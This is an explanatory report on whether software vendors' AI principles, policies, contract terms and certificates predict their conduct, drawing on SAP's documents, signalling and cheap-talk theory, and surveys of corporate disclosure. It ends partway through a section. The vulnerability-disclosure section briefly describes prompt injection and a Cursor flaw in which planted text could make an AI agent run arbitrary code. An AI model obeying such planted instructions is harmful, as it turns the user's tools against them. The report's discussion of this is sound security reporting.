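# Do software vendors' AI principles predict what their products do?

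## What vendors publish about AI, and what it would mean for it to predict conduct

Companies that sell business software now publish lists of values for artificial intelligence (AI), responsible-AI pages, rules for staff and customers, promises about customer data, and certificates from outside auditors. Buyers read this material when they choose a product, and regulators may hold a company to it. People whose payslips or job applications pass through the software often have nothing else to go on. Evidence is needed to establish whether any of this material helps these readers predict how a company behaves. The question has to be framed carefully, because a company can be sincere in a statement that gives readers no information about its conduct.

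Most of these vendors, which sell software containing AI to other organisations, do not build the AI themselves. A payroll vendor, for example, may want to let its customers' employees ask why their net pay fell in March. It rents a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) from a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that train the most capable general models. When an employee types a question, the vendor's software looks up the payslip, adds instructions the vendor wrote, sends everything to the laboratory's servers and shows the reply. The laboratory controls the model's training. The vendor controls the instructions, the choice of data to send and any checks on the answer, while the employer decides whether to switch the feature on. The employee has no say in these choices but bears the consequences of a wrong answer. A customer-support product works the same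 way, with a complaint in place of the payslip.

SAP, the German company whose software runs accounts, purchasing and personnel records for large organisations, is a far bigger vendor with a similar arrangement. In a summary of its releases for the last quarter of 2025, SAP (2026) reported having 350 AI features and offering customers models from Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Under its *AI Terms*, the contract terms for these features, SAP (2024) may add, remove or exchange models at any time. In version 3.0 of its *Global AI Ethics Policy*, in force since June 2026, SAP acknowledges that its level of control depends on whether it developed a component itself or obtained it from someone else. So a vendor's statement about "our AI" is partly about another company's product, which may have changed by the time the buyer's employees use it.

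### Why vendors publish

Large buyers send prospective vendors questionnaires about AI, and a public page answers the easier questions in advance. SAP's responsible-AI page directs customers who want official answers to AI security inquiries to its Trust Center or their account executive. As a buyer, SAP (2026) attaches *AI Procurement Supplemental Terms* to its own purchases whenever a supplier provides AI or uses AI to do the work. Such a supplier, even a small one, thus takes on AI obligations from a company that must also satisfy its own customers.

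Investors also ask about companies' AI policies, often through organisations that score companies on what they disclose. In the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook*, Lombana Diaz and Welsch (2023) report that SAP is among the 12.4% of 2,972 assessed companies with a policy to ensure human oversight. They present this alongside praise for SAP as a leader in putting responsible AI into operation, which treats having a policy as evidence of good practice.

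Expected regulation also motivates vendors, and SAP is fairly open about this. SAP writes in its policy that ethical AI builds trust, speeds adoption, reduces legal and operational risk, supports regulatory readiness and creates a competitive advantage. A vendor could gain trust, faster adoption and a competitive advantage merely by persuading customers that its AI is ethical, but persuasion alone would not lower its legal risk or prepare it for regulation, at least not for long. SAP gives both kinds of motive together, which is one reason why a vendor's motives are a poor guide to its conduct.

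Vendors can also adopt principles that others wrote. In 2018 SAP wrote seven principles in its own words, among them "We enable business beyond bias", which SAP (2022) reprinted in the first version of its ethics policy. The current list has ten headings that SAP adapted from a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI, and any other vendor can use the same ten.

### Five kinds of statement

What vendors publish falls into five kinds, and they differ in how easily an outsider could check them.

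Principles, which state values without naming specific actions, are the hardest statements to check. SAP's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, for example, consist of ten headings, such as "Fairness and non-discrimination", and a commitment to go beyond what the law requires. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show a heading to be false. Headings are also easy to edit because nothing depends on their exact wording. The first heading on an older copy of SAP's *Responsible AI* page was "Proportionality and do no harm", and it is now just "Proportionality". Nothing suggests that SAP shortened it because it intends to do harm.

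A policy is a published rule about what the vendor or its customers may or must do with AI. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, treats principles as precursors to policies, which prescribe concrete actions. It adds that high-level principles lend themselves especially easily to "ethics washing", the promotion of an ethical image for the sake of reputation, though it attributes the washing to the failure to put principles into regular practice, not to writing them. Some policies can be checked from outside. SAP, for example, requires all its user interfaces to display a short notice when someone is using an AI feature or looking at its result, and anyone with a login can test that. Other rules are harder to check because they refer to documents the public can't read. SAP's ethics policy requires compliance with a Global Development Policy and a set of Product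 Standards, and marks both as internal. The handbook that explains how to apply the policy carries a disclaimer in which Lombana Diaz and Welsch call it a general guide, "not meant to advise, implement, or replace" any process.

A data-use commitment is a promise about whether the vendor keeps customer data, shares it or uses it to train models. SAP promises not to share customer data with other vendors to train or improve their language or image models, but it does not promise that SAP itself won't train on the data. SAP says on the same page that it may use customer data to improve existing AI features, subject to the customer agreement. It may also use the data to develop new features if the customer has accepted a "product development schedule", from which the customer can later opt out.

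A contract term is a promise in the agreement between vendor and customer. WalkMe (2026), an SAP subsidiary whose software guides people through other software, promises in its contract to use only "stateless" third-party models. The contract defines these as models that are no longer being trained, that store no inputs or outputs, and whose inputs and outputs are not used to improve them. A customer who found otherwise would have a claim for breach of contract.

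But contracts assign duties to customers as well as vendors. Philipp Herzig, SAP's technology chief, told the trade publication FutureCIO that a strict ethics policy requires human oversight in every AI use case and that humans always have to be the last decision maker. Under SAP's *AI Terms*, the customer must assess what the AI produces, by human review among other means, before relying on it, and SAP's promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer does not extend to that output. WalkMe's customers must likewise maintain human oversight and approval over whatever its AI agents do. Herzig's remark can be consistent with SAP's contract, but a buyer who had heard only the remark might suppose that SAP provides the human review that the buyer has agreed to provide.

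The last kind of publication is the certificate, an outside body's finding that a firm meets a written standard. SAP holds one under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers SAP's AI governance and certain products, including its assistant Joule. A third party has checked SAP against this standard, but the standard does not test whether a given product treats people fairly. SAP's headline for the certificate has blurred this distinction, changing from "AI governance and provisioning" on the older copy of the page to "ethical AI governance" on the current one. Certificates can also become contract terms. According to SAP's list of customer agreements, its data processing agreement defines its obligation to maintain applicable certifications.

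This ordering is only a first guess, because how easily a statement can be checked also depends on its wording. A precisely worded policy, like the one on AI notices, is easier to check than a contract clause that tells the customer to use AI "responsibly".

### Four tests of a sentence

A statement is auditable if an outsider with suitable access could find it true or false. Four questions help to decide whether a statement qualifies. Does it name a control, meaning a concrete safeguard such as a bias test, a register of models or a human review step? Does it specify which products, customers and data it covers? Is there a record that would prove it? Are there consequences if the vendor breaks it?

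SAP claims to deliver AI "based on the highest ethical and security standards". The claim presumably covers everything SAP makes, but it names no control or consequence, and no document would prove it. The word "highest" seems to invite a comparison with other vendors, but that comparison is impossible because SAP does not identify the standards.

The page also makes a much more specific commitment: "Every SAP AI use case has to go through" an ethics impact assessment. That scope is broad, although much depends on what SAP counts as a use case. Under the 2022 policy, SAP assessed the learning systems it developed itself. The 2026 policy also covers AI that SAP buys from suppliers and embeds, resells or uses in-house, but SAP only recommends that most partner companies follow it. SAP's AI Ethics Office runs the process and sorts use cases by risk, which should produce records. An auditor with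 access could pick thirty features at random from the list of 350 and ask for their assessments. One missing assessment would show that the claim is false. The commitment is weaker on consequences. SAP explains on its training site that staff review high-risk cases and may escalate or stop them, and the 2022 policy gave employees an anonymous whistleblower route. These measures address risky use cases and colleagues who ignore the rules, but they offer nothing to a customer whose product skipped the assessment.

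Finally, SAP promises that when a feature relies on a model hosted by a third party, the model provider processes the customer's data but does not store or otherwise retain it. The control and its scope are both definite, but the promise concerns conduct on another company's servers. To check it, an auditor would need SAP's agreement with the provider and the provider's storage settings and logs, and a payroll clerk's employer has access to neither. SAP adds that it honours all the rights and duties in its cloud agreement concerning customer data, so a breach might well have contractual consequences, but the customer has to read the contract to find them.

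### Consistent and predictive

If the auditor draws thirty features and finds thirty assessments, that would show that SAP is consistent: it does what it says, at least on this point. A buyer could rely on the same sentence from another vendor only if the sentence were predictive, meaning that vendors that publish it have the matching control more often than vendors that do not. Consistency can be judged from a single firm, but prediction has to be measured across many, and either can occur without the other. If every vendor in a market encrypted its customers' data and half of them advertised it, all the advertisers would be consistent, but advertising encryption would not predict whether a vendor used it.

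Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 vendors test their AI features for bias. If 90% of those 300 publish a statement about fairness, and so do 60% of the 700 that don't test, then 39% of the vendors with a statement test for bias, compared with 30% of all vendors. The vendors that don't test need not be lying, because a vendor that has never tested anything can still say "we are committed to fairness." If the statement required outside proof, so that only 10% of the vendors without a test could publish it, and the other numbers stayed the same, 79% of the vendors with a statement would test for bias.

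| | All vendors | Publish if anyone can write the statement | Publish if the statement needs outside proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the control | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Lack the control | 700 | 420 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 340 |
| Share with the control | 30% | 39% | 79% |

Before reading anything, a buyer should put the chance that a vendor has a bias test at 30%. After reading the easy statement, the chance is 270 out of 690, or 39%. After reading the statement that needs proof, it is 270 out of 340, or 79%. The results differ because vendors with the test are 1.5 times as likely as vendors without it to publish the easy statement (90% against 60%), but nine times as likely to publish the one that needs proof. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by either ratio gives the new odds for that statement.

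Persuading more vendors with the test to publish the easy statement would hardly make it more informative. If all 300 of them published it, the chance that a vendor publishing it has the test would rise only to 300 out of 720, about 42%. The statement's value as evidence depends almost entirely on how many vendors without the test can also make it.

A study can correctly find that published statements predict controls even when a vendor's statement is nearly useless to a particular buyer. In the easy case, 39% of publishers have the test, compared with 30 of the 310 silent vendors, or about 10%. A statistician comparing the two groups would report a strong association. But many buyers now have shortlists made up entirely of publishers. For them, a statement only raises the likelihood that a vendor has the test from 30%, the rate among all vendors, to 39%.

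### Why a statement might inform, or fail to

Economists and sociologists have thought about this problem in other settings, and their theories amount to different guesses about those two publication rates.

In signalling theory, a signal can separate two groups if it costs one group less than the other. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models an employer who cannot tell before hiring which workers are worth 1 and which are worth 2. Education to level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, and does not make either group more productive. The employer believes that workers with at least y* of education are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. A less productive worker would net 2 − y* by reaching the threshold and 1 without education, so stays out if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker would net 2 − y*/2 by reaching it,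 so gets the education if y* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups and makes the employer's belief true. If education cost both groups y, every worker would compare 2 − y* with 1 and face the same choice, so the employer could not use a diploma to tell the groups apart.

Publishing AI principles costs every vendor about the same. An outside audit of bias testing costs less for a vendor that already tests and keeps the results than for one starting from scratch. Under Spence's account of signaling, one would therefore expect certificates and audited claims to carry information and principles to carry none. Spence also warns in a footnote that a signal's cost may track one kind of ability and not another. This applies rather well to certificates, since one that is cheaper for firms with good paperwork distinguishes firms by their paperwork.

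Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", and a principle meets all three conditions. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm that has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to mislead the firm, so it can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she would say the same thing either way, so the firm learns nothing from what she says. If she would like to seem a little better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she cannot do, vague talk can still tell the firm roughly how able she is.

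On fairness, every vendor wants buyers to believe that it tests for bias, whether or not it does, like the Sally who wants the job whether or not she is suited to it. Vendors' interests are closer to buyers' when it comes to whether the product suits the buyer. A payroll vendor whose assistant explains deductions well but calculates them badly has some reason to admit it, since a customer who relies on the calculations will complain and then cancel. Buyers might therefore give more weight to what vendors write about their products' limits than to what they write about their values, although such warnings also limit liability. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also note that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so statements about values may be slightly informative,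 even though the theory treats them as uninformative.

Cheap talk has to be unverifiable, so a claim that is easy to check doesn't count, however little effort it took to write. That condition matters a great deal in this market. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), a paper on firms that overstate how much AI they use or how well it works, compares the practice with greenwashing and attributes the opportunity for both to claims that outsiders find hard to verify.

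Sociologists put less weight on the vendor's calculation and more on what others expect of it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt offices, programmes and policies largely because society regards them as the mark of a proper organisation, and that adopting them improves an organisation's chances of survival whether or not they do any good. Because these structures often get in the way of the work, organisations separate their formal commitments from their daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They observed that a "logic of confidence and good faith" then takes the place of inspection. An ethics team may sincerely believe in its policy while the product team releases software without following it.

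If this account is right, AI statements should multiply when customers, investors and governments begin to expect them, while firms change little about how they build products. The vendors under the most scrutiny should publish first and at greatest length. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to technology companies through 25 interviews, mostly with people who work on AI ethics. It borrowed a distinction from earlier organisational research between policy-practice decoupling, where staff do not follow a firm's rule, and means-ends decoupling, where they follow it but it does not achieve its purpose. The paper suggests that AI ethics is a likely case of means-ends decoupling, because its outcomes are hard to measure and openly neglecting a published rule looks bad. The interviews date from around 2022, but *What We Know about Responsible AI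 Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) still finds limited training and uneven organisational support for the people who do this work.

Means-ends decoupling also limits the four tests. An auditor may find an impact assessment for every SAP feature without learning whether any of them changed a feature.

The remaining view is the most optimistic that published promises predict conduct. It holds that vendors have reason to keep a public promise because breaking it can lead to a contract claim, a lost renewal, or a regulator's action where the law treats the promise as a representation, a statement of fact on which a customer may rely. A vendor without the promised control will then publish a false promise only if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If the promise wins a sale worth $100,000 and exposure would cost $1 million, lying is profitable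 only while the chance of exposure is under 10%. Reputation can provide some of the same deterrence. Spence remarks that the costs in his model stand in for the reputation for reliability that more prominent participants in a market acquire, and a vendor that has to win the same customers' renewals every year is far more prominent than a job applicant.

If this is right, specific and checkable promises should be predictive and vague ones should not, because nobody can show that a vague promise was broken. We would also expect lawyers to narrow the wording until the vendor is sure it can keep the promise. SAP's documents seem to fit this pattern closely. In its current policy, SAP makes "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the AI it delivers complies with its principles, and holds customers solely responsible for using it lawfully and as intended. SAP's 2022 policy, since superseded, ended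 with a notice that its contents were "not a commitment, promise, or legal obligation" to deliver any functionality, though this was apparently boilerplate that SAP attached to its publications generally. Such hedges make the promises less binding, but they are also mild evidence that the vendor's lawyers think unhedged promises are binding.

### Size and silence

Company size is the first of two problems in measuring whether statements predict controls. Large vendors publish more because they have lawyers, communications staff and demanding customers, and they have more controls because they have security teams and auditors. Meyer and Rowan cite older research in which size makes an organisation's internal relations more complex, and that complexity calls for formal structure. Statements and controls can therefore occur together even if a statement adds nothing to what the vendor's headcount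 already predicts.

In another hypothetical case, 200 of the same 1,000 vendors are large. Of these, 80% have the control and 90% publish a statement. Of the 800 small vendors, 17.5% have the control and 30% publish. Within each group, publication is unrelated to the control, so a large vendor with a bias test is no more likely to publish than a large vendor without one. Of the 420 vendors that publish, 186 (44%) have the control, compared with 114 (20%) of the 580 that don't. A study that ignores size would therefore find that publication predicts the control, but the statement is no help to a buyer who knows whether the vendor is large or small, as every buyer does.

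The other mistake is to assume that a vendor that publishes nothing lacks the control. In the first worked example, silence seemed more informative than publication, because only 10% of silent vendors had the control. That result depended on the assumption that 90% of vendors with the control publish. If only 40% of them publish, along with 10% of vendors without the control, then 180 of the 810 silent vendors have the control. That is 22%, not far below the 30% of all vendors that have it.

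There are several reasons to expect a lower figure. The two SAP rulebooks marked as internal may well contain the company's most concrete safeguards, which outsiders cannot count. Small vendors may test carefully but have no one to write it up. Ali and colleagues found that many of the people they approached would not be interviewed, some because of non-disclosure agreements and some on the advice of company lawyers. Farrell and Rabin describe another game, in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing but prefers to keep quiet because the firm will pay her less if she reveals it before she is hired. They find it implausible that the firm could get the information by treating every refusal as an answer. A vendor that describes its safeguards in detail may likewise help attackers, competitors or a future plaintiff, so it has reason to say little however good the safeguards are. Researchers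 who score a missing page as a missing control will be wrong most often about vendors with such reasons to keep quiet.

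## Surveys of published AI statements

The simplest way to study vendors' AI statements is to collect them and count what they contain. The counts are good evidence of how common each kind of statement is and how specific companies are, but poor evidence about controls, which a company may have without publishing them.

### Many strategies, few safeguards

The largest survey is the AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Their report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The project gathered each company's annual reports, responsible-AI pages, privacy and security policies and similar documents. A language model then read them and filled in a questionnaire. It was instructed to answer a question only where a document gave the answer explicitly, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate notes field.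 Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the Foundation and UNESCO thank only 14 for sharing their practices, so nearly all the data come from what companies had already published.

| What the company publicly reports | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
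| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Adherence to a named governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Controls against bias | 9% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

The figures fall as the items get closer to daily work. Outside checks are rarer still. Of the companies that report controls against bias, 2% mention a third-party audit, or about five companies in the whole sample.

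Decoupling would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary discretion. About 1,300 companies report a strategy and about 80 report a model register. If every company with a strategy also kept a register, about 15 out of 16 would not be reporting it. That share is high but not implausible, because a register is an internal list that few customers would ask to read. The number of unreported registers could be anywhere from zero to more than a thousand, and the count doesn't narrow that range.

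The Foundation and UNESCO write that 72% of companies do not report any AI impact assessment, and add that a lack of disclosure does not confirm inaction. Fowler (2026), the Foundation's director of responsible business, omitted this caution in a later summary, *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, and wrote that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments. A buyer or journalist who started from the summary would wrongly conclude that the survey had shown most companies do no such assessments.

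The language model may also have misread some statements, and the published account of the method gives no error rate. Even a small error rate would matter for the rarest items. If the model wrongly credited 1% of companies with a register they never mentioned, about 30 of the 80 registers counted would be mistakes. The instruction to accept only explicit statements makes the opposite error more likely, because the model could miss safeguards that a company described loosely.

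Software vendors fall within the initiative's 355 information technology companies. Among these IT companies, 26.6% name a governance framework, twice the rate for the whole sample. About 25% report a policy for checking the quality of training data, and about 17% report one for sharing data with outside AI suppliers. The data-sharing policy matters most for vendors that rent their models from frontier laboratories. About 17 IT companies have a model register, which is roughly 5% of the IT group and 21% of all the companies in the sample that have one. The Foundation and UNESCO list software as a sub-group but report no separate results for it, so all these figures also include makers of chips and hardware.

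The framework figure is less impressive than it looks. Among companies that name a framework, 53% cite the EU's AI Act. Citing it creates no new duty, because the Act is a law that binds the companies it covers whether or not they mention it, and doesn't bind others. Another 43.6% cite something not on the initiative's list of standard frameworks, including some in-house approaches that outsiders couldn't compare with anything.

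One result resembles prediction, but it links one statement to another. Of the 836 companies that report an impact assessment, 28.7% also report a human-oversight policy. That is nearly five times the rate among the remaining companies, which the other published totals imply is about 6%. This may be because companies with a working risk process have both safeguards, or because companies that write long reports mention more things.

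### Who gets counted

Report length depends partly on company size, and the initiative provides real figures for the size problem illustrated earlier with invented vendors.

| What the company publicly reports | Companies worth $50 billion or more | Companies worth under $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 60% | 33% |
| A dedicated AI oversight body | 50.8% | 30% |
| Dedicated AI governance resources | 46.5% | 22% |
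| Independent AI ethics resources | 16.4% | 6% |

Large companies are a little under twice as likely as small ones to report a strategy, but nearly three times as likely to report independent ethics resources. Geography may explain some of the gap, since half of the small companies are in Asia and 45% of the large ones have their headquarters in North America. Companies in different regions face different laws and expectations about what to disclose.

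"Small" is also relative here, because the project ranked companies within each sector by market value and number of employees and favoured those at the top. Investors could then nominate companies to replace lower-ranked ones. A privately owned payroll vendor with 50 staff had practically no chance of selection. Most of the figures for small listed companies are roughly half those for large ones, so the rates among small private vendors are unlikely to be higher than those in the right-hand column, but the initiative has no data on such vendors.

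### What companies write, and who asked them to

The World Benchmarking Alliance, which scores influential companies on their social impact, found that 33 large technology companies had published AI principles in 2021, 52 in 2023 and 71 in 2024 (*Plugging the AI transparency gap*, 2025). By early 2026 the number was 77 out of 200, according to the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. Only 24 of the 200 explained how they govern AI internally, and none showed that it had fully assessed how its AI affects human rights.

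Part of the rise came from investor pressure. In 2022 a coalition of investors convened by the Alliance began asking 44 technology companies to publish AI principles, and 19 of them did so for the first time within about a year and a half. Some companies acknowledged that the coalition had prompted or hastened the decision. The Alliance has an interest in showing that its campaign works, and it offers no comparison with similar companies that investors did not approach. Still, companies gain little by admitting that they published principles because shareholders asked, so the admission is fairly credible. It also fits Meyer and Rowan's account of why formal commitments spread. For a buyer, this means that some of these principles are mainly evidence of investor pressure.

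The number of companies with an ethical AI committee or similar body rose from 19 to 41 between 2023 and 2024, but the Alliance found that details of how companies implement their principles "remain elusive".

Publication dates are no better as a guide. ServiceNow, a large vendor of software for handling requests and workflows inside companies, first published AI principles in 2025. Oracle, one of the largest business-software companies, had still not published any in early 2026. This does not show that ServiceNow had no safeguards in 2024 or that Oracle has none now.

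Ethical vocabulary is common in companies' AI strategies. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) covers an earlier set of 1,000 companies from the AI Company Data Initiative and found that 71% of those with an AI strategy included ideas such as "ethical", "safe" or "trustworthy". Only 41% reported making their AI policies accessible to employees or requiring staff to acknowledge them.

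Organisations do not all mean the same thing by "responsible AI". *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, by Guy, Cox and colleagues from the British research project FRAIM, analysed 80 policies from more than 60 organisations in eight sectors. It found 31 distinct principles, only ten of which appeared in more than half of the documents. The principles varied by sector, as did the readers expected to put them into practice. The study concentrated on the United Kingdom and on policies current in May 2024, and not all of the organisations were companies, let alone software vendors. But it suggests that a hospital and its software supplier may both use the term "responsible AI" on their websites and list different principles under it.

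Technology companies publish similar AI principles. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) compared the principles of 19 companies that develop AI. All 19 promised fairness or something close to it, so that promise cannot help a buyer choose between them. Eighteen promised transparency or explainability, and seventeen promised security or safety.

The Foundation and UNESCO also tried to measure tone by running sentiment-analysis software on more than 15,000 written answers, and it rated about 92% of them neutral. Answers on diversity and inclusion were positive more often than answers on governance and security. The researchers suggest that the neutral answers may reflect honesty about unfinished work. This seems generous, since corporate policies are usually written in a flat style whatever the company's practices. So few companies took part directly that the language model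 must have filled in most of the answers, and some of the neutrality may come from the model.

### Looking for what followed the principles

De Laat looked for signs that 24 AI companies had acted on AI principles. Nineteen had their own principles, and five had joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members commit to upholding its tenets. He searched the web in English, up to early 2021, for anything the companies had published about implementation.

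Seven of the 24 companies, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing on the subject. Fourteen showed no concrete steps to govern AI, and half had produced neither training materials nor software tools for responsible AI. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done far more than the rest, and de Laat concluded that the charge of ethics washing did not apply to them. His best evidence was the software they had released for detecting bias, explaining a model's predictions and resisting attacks. Much of it was open source, so anyone could test it. That is much better evidence than a web page, but it doesn't show that the companies' own product teams use the tools.

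Four of the 24 companies sold business software, and all four listed inclusivity among their principles, so their practices can be usefully compared on a small scale. SAP had an internal steering committee, an external advisory panel whose members it named, and a course on trustworthy AI. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, had an advisory council, an ethics office, a review board and a training module on bias. Its software also let customers building a predictive model mark a field such as race as protected, and warned them if another field was acting as a proxy for it. The Finnish company TietoEVRY had appointed AI ethics engineers and trainers and ran an internal ethics certification, but de Laat found no governance body there. At Sage, a British vendor of accounting and payroll software, he found only efforts to make its teams more diverse.

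A buyer in 2021 could not have used the shared principle to tell these four apart. The details would have helped, and some were easy to check. For example, a customer could load a data set into Salesforce's software and see whether the warning appeared.

Four companies can't establish a pattern, and the study has no comparison group. All 24 companies had committed to principles, so de Laat could examine whether they were consistent but not whether they did more than companies that had made no commitment. He also left out companies without substantial AI expertise because he thought they could do little to change the technology. This excludes ordinary vendors that add another company's model to their products. The search is more than five years old, so it is best read as a record of how little most early signatories could show.

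A later study applied a stricter version of the same idea to the companies that build the models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the promises that 16 companies, including Salesforce and Adobe, had made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave credit only where they found public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The average score was 53%, and individual companies ranged from 13% to 83%. Researchers could score business-software vendors against their own policies in the same way, but a low score could again mean either a missing safeguard or an undisclosed one.

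### When the published page is the safeguard

This ambiguity largely disappears for vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outside security researchers where to report a flaw in a vendor's product, which flaws the vendor wants to hear about, and sometimes whether it will pay for reports or promise not to sue. Such a policy has to be public to work. If researchers can't find an address to write to, the vendor has no public reporting channel, even if its internal documents provide for one.

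Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for these policies at 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI-related categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm whose clients use the lists when buying products. The sample includes frontier laboratories, makers of AI applications and makers of tools for building AI, but no company that had only put a chatbot on its website. The researchers searched the vendors' own sites, the standard file in which a website can list its security contact, and bug-bounty platforms, which connect security researchers with companies that pay for reports.

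The survey found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). About 40% offered rewards, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors explain which AI problems researchers may report or where to send them. The 115 "silent" vendors have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to cover AI. Only seven of the 103 "restrictive" vendors explicitly turn away reports about AI, although the label suggests deliberate refusal. The other 96 have no channel, and some of them may be young companies that have not set one up yet.

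A policy that does not mention AI vulnerabilities is also weak evidence that the vendor refuses to fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, has such a policy, yet it fixed a vulnerability in which text planted by an attacker could make its AI agent run arbitrary code on a user's computer.

The policies that do mention AI are often specific about what can be reported. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and four excluded them. Only one accepted reports of hallucination, where a model produces plausible falsehoods, and six excluded them. Amazon said it excluded them because such problems have no clear effect on security. Most of these channels would therefore be of little use to an employee whose payroll assistant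 invents a reason for a deduction, though the vendor might well fix the error if the employer complained to customer support.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures, covering 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database has incidents from 2012, but the first policy to mention AI dates from 2018, when Tripadvisor added a line excluding its AI product.

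The comparison shows that the industry's policies and its publicised failures concern different things. It does not show whether vendors with better policies have fewer failures, because the researchers compared totals and did not match each vendor's policy with its own record. Matching them would be difficult with this database, which depends heavily on press coverage and would probably never include a wrong payslip at a small employer. OpenAI alone accounts for about a fifth of the company mentions. Famous companies attract reporters and also tend to have the most developed policies, so a simple match might well associate better policies with more failures.

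Vendors that build on someone else's model also cannot fix product flaws that originate in that model. Nearly half of the model providers in the sample mentioned AI in their policies, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass reports on to the model provider or disclose which AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy. They warn that their results may not hold for smaller vendors that put off-the-shelf AI into simpler products. A preliminary look suggested that these vendors had not yet begun to address AI in their disclosure policies.

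## Statistical comparisons of what firms say with what they do

Testing whether a company's statements predict its conduct requires a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the company's own publications. Finance researchers have built such measures for listed companies. They have mostly studied claims about how much AI a firm uses, not how responsibly the firm uses it, but a study of vendors could borrow their methods.

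### Talk and walk

In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) compared what managers of US listed companies said about AI between 2016 and 2024 with the number of AI specialists their companies employed. Li measured talk using managers' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls with investors. For each year, Li trained a program that places words used in similar contexts close together, and took the 100 terms nearest to "AI". ChatGPT then answered a fixed list of questions about each passage containing one of these terms, and Li kept only passages about AI that the company was developing itself with skilled staff. To calculate the talk score, Li multiplied the number of times each term occurred by its closeness to "AI", added up the results, divided by the number of words spoken and multiplied by 100. A term with a closeness of 0.8 that a manager uses ten times in 4,000 words adds 0.2 to the score.

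The "walk" measure comes from employees' résumés. For each company, Li counted the jobs whose descriptions contained one of that year's AI terms and divided by the number of jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter. Because employees may also relabel old work as AI, Li checked both measures against patents. When a company's share of AI staff rose, it went on to file more AI patents, and these were more valuable and more often cited. The link lasted at least two years. When a company talked more about AI, it did not go on to file more patents, and if anything it filed slightly fewer.

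The 2025 paper and a later conference poster, both written solely by Li, report one study of 20,135 quarterly observations from 721 companies. The paper counts statements about current AI development as talk, while the poster counts statements about plans.

Li's poster identifies 246 cases, between early 2016 and mid-2022, in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff in the following two years. These cases are the study's most direct evidence of empty talk, but they can't be turned into a rate, because Li does not report how many companies followed through on their plans. Some of the 246 may have changed their minds or abandoned a project, which is different from claiming a capability they never meant to build. The cases also stop before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because later ones would not have had two full years of hiring data.

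Managers had a reason to talk about AI, since talk went with higher share returns at first. In the poster, a one-standard-deviation (typical-sized) increase in talk went with a 0.2% higher return over the three days around the call, but within a year the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9%. A similar increase in AI staff had no immediate effect but went with a 9.3% higher return after 12 months. Both versions of the study show the early gain from talk, but the later reversal is less certain. In the 2025 paper, talk still went with higher returns a year later, and only companies that talked about AI without having AI staff did worse. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a separate study that also measures talk on earnings calls, found that investors overvalued companies with exaggerated claims for about three quarters.

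Li also found that companies talked more about AI when their managers had the most to gain from it. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies where it depended least. Their AI staffing barely changed. AI talk also jumped on calls held in the week before a company sold new shares. Privately owned vendors have no public share price to raise, but a funding round or a large tender may create a similar incentive.

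### Comparing firms, or one firm with its past

Li's best-known result, that firms' talk about AI does not predict their later AI hiring, holds in one comparison but not in another, and a buyer needs to know the difference.

In an invented example, one company mentions AI twenty times on every call and 5% of its staff are AI specialists, while another mentions it twice and 1% are. If these figures never change, an outsider can tell from the talk alone which company has the larger share of specialists. But a statistician who compares each company only with its own past will find no link between talk and staffing, because neither has changed.

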